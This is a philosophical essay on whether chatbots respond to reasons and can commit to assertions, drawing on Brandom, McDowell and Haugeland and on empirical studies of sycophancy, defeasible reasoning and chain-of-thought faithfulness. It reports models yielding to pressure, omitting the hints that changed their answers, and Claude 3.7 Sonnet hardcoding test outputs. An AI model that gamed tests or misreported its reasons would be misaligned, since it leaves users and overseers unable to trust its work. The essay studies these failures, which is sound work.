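When the first answer was hidden, Gemma had no earlier judgement in view to reconsider, so it is a little misleading to say that it changed its mind. It was answering the question afresh with an extra piece of information. The trials with visible answers are closer to what the conceptualist cares about. In those trials, Gemma responded to the advice, which was a reason, but also to having already answered, which wasn't. People are also influenced by their previous answers. Kumaran and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged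 which way some dots were moving, and their later estimates of the exact direction leaned towards their earlier judgement.

### Objections and pressure

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) proposes a definition that separates good objections from mere pressure. A model is independent of pressure if

π(· | P, C, Q) = π(· | ∅, C, Q)

Here π stands for the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers, Q is the question, C is a text containing evidence, and P is an authority's assertion, with ∅ for no assertion. The equation means that the assertion should make no difference to the answer. A model that never changed its answer would satisfy the equation, so the model must also respond to the evidence in C.

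An authority's word is often evidence, which is a problem for this definition. The man who thought he had arthritis in his thigh was right to believe his doctor rather than treat her statement as pressure. The equation makes sense only if C already contains everything the authority knows.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, treat a user's assertion as weak evidence. They took exam questions that a model had answered correctly and added a sentence in favour of a wrong answer. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The models switched to the wrong answer more often when the sentence cited an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a textbook, than when it gave the user's own belief. They also followed a source more often if the prompt said it was usually right. When the user and a credible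 source backed different wrong answers, models that switched usually chose the source's answer.

The researchers also tested whether the models were trying to please the user, by telling them either that the user would see their answer or that only a private grader would. They confirmed separately that the models could distinguish the two cases. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both, so these models don't seem to have held one answer while giving the user another.

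The most informative comparison included questions that the models had first answered wrongly as well as ones they had answered correctly. On the wrong ones, the added sentence gave the correct answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's 27% of the time. For Sonnet 5 the figures were 78% and 98%. Opus 5 changed its answers less often, but it responded almost the same way to a user's hunch as to a textbook. This is partly reasonable, because the textbook was only mentioned in the prompt and might not have existed. Even so, a model can score well on a test of sycophancy by rarely changing its answers, even when the suggested correction is right.

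Shapira and colleagues then studied two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. In each, they set 1,000 of the billions of weights to zero, choosing ones that made the model more likely to give in to users. The models gave in less often, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources, even correct ones. Their other abilities hardly changed. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns of the same side effect in other attempts to make open models less sycophantic. Giving in to users and accepting corrections from reliable sources seem to depend partly on the same weights.

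The evidence on how models respond to arguments, as opposed to cited sources, is mixed. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, and the rebuttals that persuaded them contained better reasoning on average. But a casual, confident rebuttal persuaded them most often. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), models acted as judges in legal cases. The quality of the legal arguments had a significant effect in fewer than a third of the set-ups, but those included all four Claude models.

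Models sometimes respond less to claims with better support. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), models that process both images and text gave in 57.91% of the time when the prompt just stated a wrong answer, 45.11% when it appealed to an authority and 39.78% when it appealed to other people's agreement. Perhaps the models treated the bare statement as part of the question and the appeals as opinions about it. *Resist, Update, Reject* (2026) cites a finding that base models give about twice as much weight to a source's popularity as to its reliability. So these models respond to reasons, but also to how a claim is worded and how popular its source is.

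### Evidence that should defeat a conclusion

In these tests someone recommends an answer. A defeater can be harder to deal with, because the model has to work out for itself how the new information affects its conclusion. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) tested this with made-up words, so that models couldn't rely on what they knew about real things. In a similar example, Kitylus normally glow and Deraw is a Kitylu. One should conclude that Deraw glows, and give up that conclusion on learning that Deraw is an exception. After each new fact, the researchers asked whether the conclusion still held and, in some tests, whether the fact had strengthened it, weakened it or made no difference.

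With rules of this kind, GPT-5.1 was right about 97% of the time when a new fact supported its current answer. When a new fact should have turned its "yes" into a "no", it was right only 3.5% of the time. GPT-5-mini recognised 95.4% of such facts as weakening the conclusion but changed its answer only 20.3% of the time. The researchers think such models know what the evidence shows but fail to act on it. Another explanation is that evidence can weaken a case without destroying it, as when one of five witnesses turns out to be lying. A model that took "weakened" in this ordinary sense could keep answering "yes" without contradicting itself, though the answer would still be wrong under the test's rules.

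The order of the questions also mattered. Gemma 4 31B recognised weakening facts 97% of the time if it had first said whether the conclusion held, but only 26% of the time if the question about weakening came first. Someone who understood why a fact counted against a conclusion shouldn't need the questions in a particular order.

Some models did much better. When Qwen3-32B wrote out its reasoning before answering, the gap between supporting and defeating facts shrank from 67 percentage points to about 1. In a test about categories, GPT-5.1 and Gemma 4 31B changed their answers after fewer than 1% of irrelevant facts, while Llama 3.1 8B did so after 36%. The first two were therefore good at ignoring irrelevant facts, an ability Brandom thought was very hard to explain. The researchers didn't test any people, so we don't know how well most people would do with Kitylus.

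The problems in *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) are more complicated. Some defeaters attack a conclusion, and others attack only the step to it, as the stone did with the chimpanzees' rattle. A model might have to say which claims survive a set of conflicting arguments, or add an argument that rescues a defeated claim. A separate program works out the correct results. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 82.4% of the problems completely, but only 57.5% of those where it had to identify where the support for a claim had failed and what had defeated it. The study didn't include Claude or OpenAI's commercial models.

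Deveci and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on problems of this kind, and its score on new ones rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. They then gave it a different test, Belief-R, which checks whether a model takes back an earlier conclusion when new evidence calls for it. The model almost never did so, either before or after the training. It had become much better at solving problems about defeated arguments, but no more likely to give up its own conclusions. This is a very good illustration of the difference for a conceptualist, though it comes from a very small model.

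### Proofs that a computer has checked

These failures don't show that language models can't reason. In October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many of them come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check that each step follows from earlier ones. OpenAI warns that the results without such proofs may contain errors. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. When that tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, on an earlier version of the problems.

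A confident tone doesn't affect whether Lean accepts a proof. If Lean accepts it, the steps support the theorem, whatever produced them. This doesn't show whether the model wrote each step *because* it saw that the step followed. A model could also produce valid proofs by trying a great many steps and keeping the ones Lean accepts, and then Lean would be doing much of the assessing. But there are so many possible steps that a model with no sense of what follows from what would be unlikely to get far.

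Proof also differs from the kind of reasoning that models do badly. If a set of premises proves a theorem, adding more premises can't change that, whereas one more fact made it unreasonable to conclude that Deraw glows. So a system could be superb at mathematics and still be poor at withdrawing conclusions that new facts undermine.

### Whether the chain of thought gives the real reason

Unlike a finished proof, which contains everything that supports its conclusion, a chain of thought may leave out what led the model to its answer. Researchers usually test for this by asking a question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

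*Lie to Me* (2026) uses six kinds of hint, all pointing to the same wrong answer. They include a claim that a Stanford professor favours the answer, a reference to an answer the model supposedly gave before, an ordering that always puts the hinted answer first, and a claim that someone has broken into the answer key.

The best-known rates come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, and the rates depend on the wording of the hints. *Lie to Me* notes that its more explicit hints may make models both follow and mention them more often.

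Mentioning the hint doesn't prove that it influenced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may bring up the professor only at the end, to compare his answer with its own. If the model never mentions the hint, its written reasoning may still have mattered, because the hint might have led it to think of an argument that then produced the hinted answer. *Thought Branches* (2025) looks for such effects by having a model continue its chain of thought many times from different points. This can show which sentences change the final answer, and whether a hint acts through one terrible step or through a slight bias that builds up.

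People also misreport their reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. None mentioned the position of the stockings, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap in at most about a quarter of cases, and many gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected.

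It isn't quite fair to conclude from these figures that the models are more honest than the shoppers. The position of a pair of stockings is no reason to buy it, but a professor's opinion is a reason to change an exam answer, and someone who changed hers on hearing it would usually know why. The human experiments therefore don't excuse a model that leaves the professor out of its explanation. They do show that a creature can misreport its reasons and still respond to reasons, since nobody concludes from the stockings that shoppers can't respond to reasons.

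The hint test therefore measures how well a model's explanation describes what influenced its answer. It doesn't measure whether the model responded to good reasons, since a model may have followed the professor for a good reason without saying so, or mentioned every hint but followed them all blindly.

### Reasons and texts that state them

A chatbot receives everything a user tells it as text, but that doesn't settle whether it responds only to the text or also to what the text says. Suppose a man reads on a notice that his train isn't running. He goes home because there is no train, but if he saw that the notice was a week old, he would stay on the platform. We can tell that he is responding to what the notice says about the train because of what he would do if the notice were different.

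We can ask the same about the woman and her chatbot. If she says her atlas prints "Sydney" in larger letters than "Canberra", the chatbot should keep its answer, because atlases often do this for bigger cities. If she says the atlas lists Canberra as the capital of a *state*, it should treat the atlas as unreliable. When it changes an answer for a good reason, it should also change whatever else it based on that answer, and change everything back if she later admits she misread the page. It should do all this whether she is polite or rude. A chatbot that responded only to how an objection sounded would get many of these cases wrong.

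By this standard, the models in these studies have mixed results. They distinguish reliable sources from unreliable ones, and they give up wrong answers more readily than right ones. But confident wording can influence them more than a good argument does, and Gemma 4 31B's answer about whether a fact weakened a conclusion depended on the order of the questions. The models clearly revise their answers in response to evidence, but it is much less clear whether they treat reasons as reasons, and this probably varies from one model to another.

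McDowell asks for something more specific, the ability to step back from an inclination and assess it. *SWAY* (2026) reports that six models shifted their answers when the wording of a question took one side for granted. Telling them not to be sycophantic sometimes made this worse. Having them reason about how they would answer under the opposite wording nearly eliminated the shift in most cases. This closely resembles stepping back from an inclination, except that the researchers told the models to do it. It would be more impressive if a model did this on its own whenever a user challenged its answer.

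Reasoning models sometimes write that they should check whether the user is right. To test whether this written check affects the final answer, researchers could replace its result with the opposite and see whether the answer changes to match. If it did, the model would be acting on its own assessment of the reason, at least in the sense McDowell's words require.

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every point in every possible conversation of up to an hour, and looks up what to say next. It would defend the answer "Canberra" flawlessly without assessing anything, so Block was right that behaviour alone doesn't guarantee intelligence. But nobody could build the machine, because there are far more possible conversations than atoms in the universe. If a real system handled new objections well in thousands of varied cases, the best explanation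 would be that something in it was sensitive to what those objections supported. Researchers can also look inside a language model to check.

A conceptualist could still say that a model that passed all these tests was only moved by text, but would then have to say what the man on the platform has that the model lacks. Searle could answer that the man has a brain with the right causal powers. McDowell can't easily give that answer, because he explains responding to reasons in terms of what a subject can do. He could say instead that the man is answerable for what he thinks and says, and an experiment that only counts changed answers doesn't test for that.

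## Whether a chatbot's statements commit it to anything

A woman who has to collect a prescription asks her neighbour whether the pharmacy in Mill Street is open today. He says it is. She objects that it's Sunday and the pharmacy has closed on Sundays since May. He says he was wrong and that it's closed, and she concludes that she can't collect it until tomorrow. If anyone later complains that he misled her, he can say that he took it back.

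Suppose she had asked a chatbot instead, and it had written exactly what the neighbour said. The chatbot could have taken something back only if it had first committed itself to something.

### Keeping score

Brandom gives the most detailed account of what the neighbour did. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he describes conversation as a game in which players keep score of each other's commitments and entitlements, and of their own. Someone who writes a cheque commits herself to paying, but she is entitled to write it only if she has the money. Similarly, a speaker who asserts something commits himself to it and to whatever follows from it, including consequences he hasn't noticed. He also allows others to repeat the claim on his authority, and he must defend it if they challenge it. Others normally treat him as entitled to the claim until someone has a reason to object.

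What follows from what also depends on commitments and entitlements, as Brandom (2025), in *Reasoning and Representing*, explains:

- Some claims *imply* A if nobody can be entitled to accept all of them and reject A.
- Some claims are *incompatible* with A if nobody can be entitled to accept all of them and accept A as well.

So nobody can be entitled to accept both that it's Sunday and that the pharmacy closes on Sundays while denying that it's closed today. A bystander might keep score as follows.

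| After | The neighbour's commitments | Is he entitled to them? | The woman's commitments | Is she entitled to them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| his claim | It is open today | Yes, by default | None yet | She may repeat his claim on his authority |
| her objection | It is open today | Not unless he can answer her | It is Sunday, it closes on Sundays, so it is closed today | Yes, by default |
| his retraction | It is closed today | Yes, on her authority | As before | Yes |
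| her conclusion | It is closed today | Yes | As before, and she can't collect her prescription until tomorrow | Yes, if no other pharmacy has it |

After her objection, the neighbour is still committed to a claim he can no longer defend, so he has something to take back. Even after he does, she may be slower to believe him about opening hours in future.

On Brandom's account, speakers can disagree about what someone is committed to, and a person can have a commitment without knowing it. His example is the old practice of enlisting by taking the queen's shilling. Disguised recruiting officers offered the coin to men in taverns, who found out later that they had joined the army. So the fact that a chatbot doesn't know it is committing itself is not enough to show that it isn't.

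### The chatbot in the neighbour's place

If the woman treats the chatbot as she would treat her neighbour, she fills in the table in the same way. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that a language model's output only prompts people to keep score, and that the model keeps no score itself. But the model seems to keep score too, if that means tracking who has said what and what follows from it. After conceding the point, a chatbot may add that she can't buy aspirin there today either, which depends on the new score. The asymmetry is clearer in how we react to inconsistency. If the neighbour took back his claim and then told her to hurry because the pharmacy was about to close, she would accuse him of going back on what he said, but if the chatbot did the same, she would probably say that it doesn't work very well.

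It is also hard to say who would have the commitment. While the chatbot is writing "I was wrong" to her, the same network may be telling a man across town that the pharmacy is open. If the commitments belong to the network, it has countless incompatible ones and is entitled to very few. If they belong to the single conversation, far fewer of them conflict, but the party that retracted the claim does nothing more once she closes the window. If they belong to the company, it has retracted a statement that nobody there knows about.

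Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, treated a Claude model's opening position on a question as a set of commitments and then challenged it, for example by stipulating a finding that conflicted with one of its premises. The model stayed coherent and could talk about revising its view, but in Muhammad's judgement it did not cleanly own its withdrawals. This is one conversation with one model, and "cleanly" is open to interpretation. Still, it suggests that the problem in such cases is not always incoherence, since a position can be coherent without anyone holding it.

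### Following a rule and merely fitting one

Most philosophers who deny that chatbots make assertions say that a chatbot's behavior fits the rules of language but that the chatbot doesn't follow them. The moon's path fits a law, but the moon can't try to keep the law or break it. A learner driver who stops at a red light is following a rule, and she could get it wrong.

Ludwig Wittgenstein showed in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that following a rule can't, in general, mean consulting it, for example by saying it to oneself. If the driver needs a rule to know what to do at a red light, she may also need one for what counts as a red light, and another for how to use that one. Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs*, uses this regress against the idea that a computer could follow the rules of language by having the right instructions inside it. But the regress is just as much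 of a problem for instructions in a brain. At some point a person has to act correctly without consulting anything, and so would a machine.

The opposite suggestion, which Brandom calls regularism, is that following a rule is nothing more than behaving regularly. Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to add two and writes 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 1,000. He then continues with 1,004 and 1,008 and insists that he is going on in the same way. His series does fit a formula, in which the nth number is

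2n for n up to 500, and 4n − 1000 after that

If the pupil's rule were whatever regularity his behaviour shows, he would have made no mistake. The same problem arose with the frog, which snaps at both flies and pellets. Any finite stretch of behaviour fits many patterns, and none of them determines what the pupil *ought* to have written.

Brandom argues instead that rules rest on people treating each other's behaviour as right or wrong. The teacher says "No, look what you've done", usually without stating a rule. One objection is that her corrections are also a finite stretch of behaviour, so they fit many patterns too. Brandom accepts this, and says that the corrections can themselves be correct or incorrect. He doesn't think we can explain norms entirely in terms of things that aren't norms. This avoids the regress, but it makes it hard to explain how norms began, and equally hard to say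 what a machine would have to do to be subject to them.

### Whether training on statistics can produce norms

"LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons" applies Brandom's criticism of regularism to language models. According to Sambrotta's (2026) *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, it argues that models conform systematically to patterns of inference without grasping that these patterns are norms. Children learn language from people who treat what they say as right or wrong and expect them to answer for it, whereas a model learns which words tend to follow which. Sambrotta agrees, and thinks no amount of statistical regularity could add up to a norm of inference.

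This argument seems to confuse how something acquired an ability with what the ability is. A woman might learn bridge by watching thousands of games without anyone explaining the rules. She would have only regularities to learn from, but those regularities exist because the players are following rules, and her evidence includes the times someone objected to a card. If she then plays well, and protests when an opponent fails to follow suit, it would be silly to say that she has only learned which cards tend to follow which. Text is similar, because it contains people's objections and corrections as well as their claims.

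Language models also receive something like correction after pretraining. Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, set out the usual method. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers train a separate network, the reward model, to give the preferred response a higher score. For each pair, its error is

L = −ln σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

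Here r₁ is the score of the response people preferred and r₂ the score of the other. If the scores are 2 and 1, the error is about 0.31, but if the reward model reverses them, it is about 1.31. The developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before.

Sambrotta says that such methods still leave the model with statistical norms. The formula has no term for whether the pharmacy is open, and people may prefer a response for its tone. But a description of how a child's brain cells adjust after her mother says "No, that's a cat" wouldn't include any norms either. The formula describes only how a correction takes effect, so we can't tell from it what the correction was about.

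A better reply for Sambrotta is that the mother holds her child to what the child said, whereas someone paid to compare responses isn't holding the model to anything. This difference is real, but it has nothing to do with statistics. The reply also fits better with his earlier paper, whose title alludes to Wittgenstein's remark that even God couldn't have found out whom we were speaking of by looking into our minds. Sambrotta concludes there that following a rule doesn't depend on what happens inside the one following it. If so, finding only statistics inside a model can't show that it isn't following a rule.

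### Inferentialists on the other side

Brandom distinguishes *sentience*, the kind of awareness animals have, from *sapience*, the ability to understand concepts. Many philosophers think sapience requires sentience. Ryan Simonelli's "Sapience without Sentience" (2026) defends an inferentialist approach to language models on which a system can have sapience without sentience. Inferentialism makes this easier to believe, because if understanding the word "scarlet" consists in knowing how to draw inferences with it, then a system might understand it without ever having seen anything. The system couldn't tell by looking that a scarf was scarlet, but neither can a blind man who understands the word perfectly well.

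Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, also starts from Brandom and argues that any AI system able to play Brandom's game of giving and asking for reasons belongs in the space of reasons. He doesn't think the great complexity of neural networks rules this out. Sambrotta answers arguments of this kind by saying that models lack more than sentience, because they can't have commitments and entitlements at all. So inferentialists disagree about whether playing the game well is enough to make something a player. The woman who learned bridge by watching isn't in the game until the others deal her a hand, however good she is. But they would need a good reason to refuse her, and the way she learned isn't one.

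Leighton (2026), in *Do LLMs Speak?*, distinguishes *norm-sensitivity*, the capacity to track linguistic norms and adapt to them, from *norm-responsibility*, the capacity to own one's commitments and answer for them. Leighton thinks language models have a great deal of norm-sensitivity but no norm-responsibility, and worries that if we confuse the two, companies will avoid answering for the harm their systems do. Simonelli and Marchettoni's case is mostly about norm-sensitivity, and Sambrotta's is about norm-responsibility.

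Arai and Tsugawa think inferentialism suits language models because it starts with the norms of language rather than the contents of minds, so we can apply it without first deciding whether a model has intentions or is conscious. They also think models produce meaning without representing an external world. They admit there are tensions, because Brandom's theory is about sentences and how they serve as reasons for one another, while a model works with vectors that don't correspond neatly to sentences.

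Arai and Tsugawa propose a consensus theory of truth for language models, based partly on the human preferences used in training. But the pharmacy on Mill Street would still be closed on Sundays even if everyone who wrote or rated text about the street believed it was open. Brandom's account allows for this, since a whole community can be committed to something false. He also doesn't deny that claims represent the world, and in his lecture he argues that facts exclude and require one another in the same pattern as claims do. The evidence that a model's internal "Texas" activity helps it get from Dallas to Austin also counts against the view that models work without representing anything.

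### Asserting for someone else, or in a game

A philosopher who denies that chatbots assert anything still has to explain why their output is so useful. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that the output is literally meaningless but that we engage in make-believe with it. When children say the floor is lava, the real floor determines where they may step in the game. Mallory thinks a chatbot's text is a prop like the floor. The text makes it true in the game that somebody has told us something.

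Mallory's main example is ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning what people typed into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, yet after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of how easily such a program can delude people. Mallory finds that implausible, because if she had really believed the machine was a person, she might have worried about switching it off at night. He thinks she was no more deluded than someone who cries at the theatre, and wanted privacy because she was typing about personal matters.

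We can also use make-believe to learn about the real world, as when someone remembers where Crotone is by thinking of Italy as a boot. Mallory says we do this with a pocket calculator when we "ask" it for a sum and trust its "answer". On this view, the chatbot's "I was wrong" is a retraction only within the make-believe, though the woman can still learn from it that the pharmacy is closed.

This works very well for ELIZA. It is less convincing for the woman, who would probably say she was looking something up, not imagining anything. Mallory can say that the imagining needn't be vivid, since nobody has to picture a tiny mathematician to use a calculator. But if playing the game takes so little, it is hard to see how it differs from relying on an instrument. Part of his case for meaninglessness is also out of date. He reviews the argument that bots can't follow conventions because they can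 only do what someone programmed them to do, which is true of ELIZA but a poor description of a trained network. He does limit his theory to the chatbots of the time, and he says that a network's internal states may have content even if its sentences don't.

Another suggestion is that chatbots make assertions on behalf of someone else, as a spokeswoman does for a minister. Sambrotta rejects this because there is usually nobody who has taken responsibility for the particular thing the chatbot wrote. Sometimes there is, though. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after his trip. This was against the airline's policy, and it refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its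 own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission and ordered the airline to pay. The chatbot's statement committed the airline, much as the shilling committed the man in the tavern.

Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne argued in "Chatting with Bots" (2024) that neither proxies nor make-believe can account for both sides, and that we need a category of *proto-assertion*. They got the idea from how children learn to assert things. Brandom's toddler who says that the house is on fire hasn't made a full claim, but his parents may take him partly seriously, and most people would find it odd to say that he goes from making noises to making assertions overnight. Williams and Bayne think chatbots are also somewhere between making noises and making assertions.

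Sambrotta objects that proto-assertion requires some sensitivity to norms of inference, whereas models are sensitive only to statistical norms. This objection depends on the weak argument about training. A better one is that the toddler becomes a speaker partly because his family hold him to a little more of what he says each month, and nobody does this for the chatbot during its conversations.

Sambrotta calls what chatbots produce "degenerate speech acts", which have the form of assertions without anyone to take on the commitment. This describes the problem accurately, but it doesn't help us decide when there is someone to do so.

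### Sanctions and memory

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, give two checkable requirements for a system to make assertions. Its outputs must have the function of describing, and the agents it interacts with must be able to sanction it. Butlin and Viebahn hold that a model with only pretraining fails the first requirement. Training for correctness may give a model's outputs a descriptive function, but in their view such a model still fails the second.

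The idea behind the second requirement is that breaking a commitment must have consequences. Schlangen (2025) writes, "If it cannot have consequences when broken, it's not a commitment." These can range from mild annoyance to the loss of one's freedom. Tinto (2026), in *Beyond Observable Performance*, also treats the possibility of sanctions as something that good performance can't replace. In his earlier paper, Sambrotta gives as examples blaming a roommate who ate your leftovers and jailing someone for tax evasion, and says that we can't do anything similar to a machine because it can't appreciate punishment.

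But sanctions needn't hurt. Brandom separates external sanctions, such as a beating, from internal ones, which only change what someone is entitled to do. The villagers in the fable sanctioned the boy who cried wolf by no longer treating his cries as a reason to come. The woman can similarly stop taking her chatbot's word about opening hours and check everything it says about them. If this counts as a sanction, chatbots already meet the requirement.

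Butlin and Viebahn could reply that we also stop trusting a broken thermometer, and nobody thinks this punishes the thermometer. That seems right, but it means that being open to sanctions isn't enough unless the sanction matters to whoever receives it, as losing his sheep mattered to the boy who cried wolf.

A model has no opportunity to dispute the verdicts used to train it, although training might look like a more serious sanction. A user can mark an answer as bad, and the developer can use her verdict to make such answers less likely, but this changes a later version of the model, perhaps months afterwards. The neighbour, by contrast, could have told the woman that she was thinking of the other pharmacy. Brandom's game depends on this kind of reply, because someone who can never challenge a correction isn't keeping score on anybody. Chatbots can dispute what a user says within a conversation,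 so in this respect they are closer to being players when they talk to us than when developers train them.

Memory is the easiest requirement for a chatbot to meet. It would be pointless to hold someone to a statement that neither side could remember, and the language models behind chatbots don't change when they chat. But many chatbots in 2026 can save notes from one conversation and read them in the next, so one could admit on Tuesday that it had been wrong on Sunday. Lasting memory may not be necessary for assertion anyway. Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, could still hold a conversation and say what he thought, although he soon forgot it. He could hardly keep a promise for a week, but he still asserted things. So a commitment may last only as long as a conversation. Molaison also had a life that could go well or badly for him,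 which saved notes don't give a chatbot.

The need for more than memory is clearest when a chatbot apologizes as well as correcting itself. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) argue in *Chatbot apologies* that chatbots can offer only rote apologies, because they aren't the kind of agents that can perform an apology's moral function. One can accept this and still think that a chatbot can retract a claim, since saying "It's closed, not open" corrects the score whether or not the chatbot is sorry.

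### Giving a damn

The American philosopher John Haugeland thought that understanding depends on caring, and that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that "computers don't give a damn". In "Understanding Natural Language" (1979) he discussed the sentence "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet." To see that "it" means the raincoat, one has to know why people put wet things in bathtubs. Language models now handle such sentences easily, but Haugeland also argued that some of what we say makes sense only to someone with a self to be proud or ashamed of.

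Haugeland's "Truth and Rule-Following" (1998) gives a more exact account of what caring involves. Someone who makes claims about the world must refuse to tolerate results that her own standards rule out. If a scientist gets an impossible reading, she has to check the instrument, then her methods, and if nothing else works she may have to give up the theory. Haugeland calls the attitude behind this an existential commitment, a way of living that nobody can impose on her, and says explicitly that it isn't a social status of the kind Brandom describes.

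On Brandom's account, a pharmacist who tells a customer that two tablets are safe is committed to that statement even if he doesn't care whether it is true. On Haugeland's account, if he doesn't care whether anything he says is true, he doesn't really understand what he is talking about. Haugeland's standard is harsh, but he has noticed something that scorekeeping leaves out. The pharmacist's colleagues can hold him to his statement only because some of them care whether the tablets are safe. If everyone in a community kept score but nobody cared about the facts, they would only be playing a game with words.

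Brian Cantwell Smith, who developed Haugeland's ideas in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), distinguished *reckoning* from *judgement*. Reckoning is the kind of calculation computers are extremely good at. Judgement is deliberation by someone who takes responsibility for it and treats her representations as answerable to the world, giving them up when they conflict with it. Smith thought neither deep learning nor any proposed improvement on it would produce judgement.

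His distinction helps clarify a well-known fault in coding models. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote programs that just returned the answers needed to pass their tests. Such a model treats passing the tests, rather than writing a working program, as what it has to get right. People do this too when they study only for the exam, but a student who does so in one subject usually cares about the facts in other parts of her life, such as whether her train is running.

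If caring means having feelings, we don't know how to test a machine for it, but if it means refusing to leave things wrong, we can at least look for it in what the machine does. In the pharmacy conversation, the chatbot wrote "I was wrong" as soon as the woman objected. But her information might have been out of date, since the pharmacy could have started opening on Sundays again last week. Someone who cared whether it was open would want to check before agreeing with her, and many chatbots can now search the web. A chatbot that checked without being told to, and then disagreed with her, would be holding itself to the facts and not just to what she would accept, though it would still have nothing to lose if she walked to Mill Street and found the door locked.
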